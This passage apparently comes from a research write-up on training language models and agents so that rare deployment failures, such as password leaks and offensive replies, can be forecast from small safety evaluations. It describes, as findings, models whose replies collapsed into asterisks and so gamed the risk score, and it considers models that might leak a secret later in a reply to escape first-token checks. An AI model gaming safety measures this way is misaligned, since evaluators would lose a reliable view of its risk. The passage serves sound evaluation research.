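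| Minimal-change training | 4.4 | 3.45 | 3.2 | 3.18 |

In the password game, the main method's factor of 0.20 means that its squared error would be five times the original model's if the spread were the same. By this measure, its entire 185-fold gain came from squeezing the spread. Minimal-change training had a much smaller gain but kept most of it after the same adjustment.

The spread-normalized factor is only a diagnostic, and Schwarzer and Niekum note that other ways of correcting for the squeezing would give different values. Stretching a very narrow tail back to its original width also magnifies every small irregularity in it. The value of 0.20 is therefore better evidence that the main method didn't straighten the tail than that it made the shape five times worse.

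### Training with minimal change

Minimal-change training suits a developer who has already tested a model in other ways and wants those results to stay valid. The trained models' KL divergence from the original model at the first token of the reply was 0.025 in the password game and 0.052 on WildChat, 19 and 140 times smaller than with the mask. In the WildChat runs, the trained models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. But the highest leak probability in the password game fell by a factor of about 400, instead of by 44 orders of magnitude.

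The forecast improved for every held-out password and for 33 of 40 held-out WildChat sets. For the WildChat set described earlier, the original forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The typical error for that set over 200 random splits fell from 1.5 to 0.64 orders of magnitude.

On one split of one password's task set, the forecast was too low by 10.1 orders of magnitude before training and by 0.4 after. That split was unusually favourable. Over 200 random splits, training reduced the typical error from 5.3 orders of magnitude to 2.6, and the forecasts after training were too high by 2.2 on average. The highest leak probability for this password was about 10⁻⁵ after training, so an error of two to three orders of magnitude could still affect a decision.

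This gentler method still made some prompts riskier, because the anchor constraint applies only to the training sets. In every held-out WildChat set, the probability of an offensive first word increased for at least one prompt, by up to a factor of ten.

Small evaluations limit what straightening can achieve. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that if the tail became perfectly straight without getting narrower, the squared error would fall by a factor of 4.7 in the password game and 6.2 on WildChat. About nine-tenths of the remaining error would come from chance differences between splits. Fitting the line to more scores raises the factor. On WildChat, it is between 1.7 and 3.7 with ten scores and between 22 and 31 with 200, but using 200 scores requires a much larger evaluation.

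### Training from sampled runs

Exact regret is unavailable for most agents, so Schwarzer and Niekum repeated the gridworld experiment with scores from sampled runs. They scored each layout by the negative of the agent's average return over a few runs. They calculated how much the forecast error would change if that score changed slightly, and used the result to weight an ordinary policy-gradient update for the layout. This update doesn't require knowing the best possible return.

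| Runs per layout | Reduction in squared error | Mean return (0.76 before fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5-fold | 0.16 |
| 2 | 11.5-fold | 0.54 |
| 4 | 10.4-fold | 0.72 |
| 8 | 21.8-fold | 0.81 |
| 16 | 29.7-fold | 0.91 |

With one run per layout, the agent became easier to forecast but much worse at reaching the goal. Noise in the scores is a likely cause, because training often adjusted the wrong layouts.

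With 16 runs per layout, forecastability training reduced the average squared error from 13.6 to 0.88, compared with 2.24 for return maximization. Results varied widely between training runs, so the difference between the improvement factors (29.7 for forecastability training and 10.4 for return maximization) was only about 1.4 standard errors. With 32 runs per layout, the improvement factor was 18, and three of the ten training runs became numerically unstable.

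### Different prompts in deployment

The method can also train for a known difference between evaluation and deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on the shift described earlier, in which the evaluation contains only the mildest family of password attacks. They split the training sets in the same way and stopped reshuffling them. The average squared error fell from 13.83 to 0.455. Compared with the results without the shift, the proportional improvement was about the same, but the remaining error was 6.5 times as large.

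The developer needs samples of the new prompts during training to do this, so the experiment provides no evidence about attacks that appear only after release.

### Larger language models

The first attempt with an 8-billion-parameter model improved the forecast by a factor of only 1.4. This model leaked the password so readily that many evaluation sets already contained near-certain leaks, so the original forecast had less room to improve. Training was also too short. Running it for 600 steps instead of 200 raised the factor to 6.1. Tripling the learning rate and using eight passwords per update instead of all 33 raised the factor to 34 in 200 steps.

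The harder version of the game made leaks rare again. The table gives the average improvement from the main method at four model sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Average improvement | Range over training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 510-fold | 49 to 1,801 |
| 1.7 billion | 532-fold | 73 to 1,335 |
| 4 billion | 1,499-fold | 240 to 3,820 |
| 8 billion | 131-fold | 6 to 224 |

These factors are less impressive than they look, because the original forecast is a weak standard of comparison. The original forecasts were off by four to six orders of magnitude, but a simpler forecast would have worked well for three of the four original models. Those three nearly always leaked on at least one deployment prompt, so a developer could have predicted a highest probability of 1 every time. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this guess had a squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.113 for the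 line after forecastability training. The guess works only because the original model is unsafe.

Direct risk minimization is a better comparison because it also makes the model safer. With this training, the forecasts had an average squared error of 0.56 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 7.7 for the 8-billion-parameter model. With forecastability training, the errors were 0.11 and 0.97. However, direct risk minimization gave the better forecast in one of the three runs with the larger model.

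### Tests that training never used

Training might make a policy predictable for only one forecasting method. For example, it could bend the tail so that its curvature cancels the method's usual bias when the line is fitted to ten scores, and the forecast would then fail with five or twenty. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with five methods that training had never used. They changed the number of scores and the plotting positions, and fitted a generalized Pareto distribution instead of a line. In the harder password game, the squared errors of these methods fell by factors of 153 to 632.

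This rules out a trick that works only for the original line. It is weaker evidence that the tail is straighter, because nearly any method forecasts well when the highest scores are close together.

The model might also learn to leak the password later in its reply, since the risk score covers only the first token. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 replies of up to 64 tokens from each version of the 4-billion-parameter model. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those it appeared only after the first token. The versions trained with forecastability training or direct risk minimization did not reveal it in any of the sampled replies.

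By the 3/M rule, 8,064 independent clean replies would bound the leak rate at about 0.04%. The real bound is looser because the sample contained four replies to each prompt, which aren't independent. The researchers searched only for the password itself, so they would have missed a reply that spelled it out letter by letter or gave a hint.

### When a lower score doesn't mean a safer model

Training against any measure of risk can make it a worse measure. This happened in the first attempt at forecastability training on toxic WildChat prompts, where the risk score was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast improved in all 12 training runs, by an average factor that reached 326 for one model size. But the models' replies had collapsed. On every prompt used to measure how the models had changed, the most likely first token was a pair of asterisks, and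 most sampled replies consisted of asterisks.

A model that always begins with asterisks never begins with an offensive word, so its risk is low and easy to forecast. Direct risk minimization caused the same collapse. In these runs, the penalty for changing the model applied only to the token that opens the reasoning block, which neither method changed much. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method. In the later minimal-change runs, the penalty applied to the first token of the reply, and the models still gave normal answers.

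They recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training. Reading ordinary replies was enough to reveal the asterisks. A subtler change, such as harmful advice that begins with a polite first word, would be harder to notice.

### The cost of deployment-scale scores

The researchers had to score 33 training sets of 935 prompts each, about 31,000 prompts in total, before they could forecast from 44 prompts. A developer who needs only one forecast could use those scores directly. Forecastability training makes more sense for a developer who needs many forecasts from small evaluations, such as one for each new customer's system prompt.

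The main experiments also cover a short range. The deployment sets were about 20 times as large as the evaluation sets, or about eight times as large in the minimal-change runs on WildChat. Training the same way for a forecast from 1,000 tasks to a billion would require sets of a billion tasks. A developer could train on smaller sets, but the forecast would then depend on the tail staying straight beyond them, which is the assumption the training was meant to make safer.

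The trained language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their risk scores covered a single token. Schwarzer and Niekum helped develop both methods in this section, so the results need independent checks. They have released their code, and a gridworld training run takes an hour or less on 16 processor cores. A replication of the password game would have to generate new attack prompts, because they did not release the originals.

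A larger obstacle is a kind of task that the training sets lack. The traps and optimized attacks were rare, but the training sets contained them, so training could lower their scores. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new layouts and passwords but no new kinds of failure. The forecastability loss, like a clean evaluation, can't distinguish two policies that differ only on a kind of task it doesn't cover.
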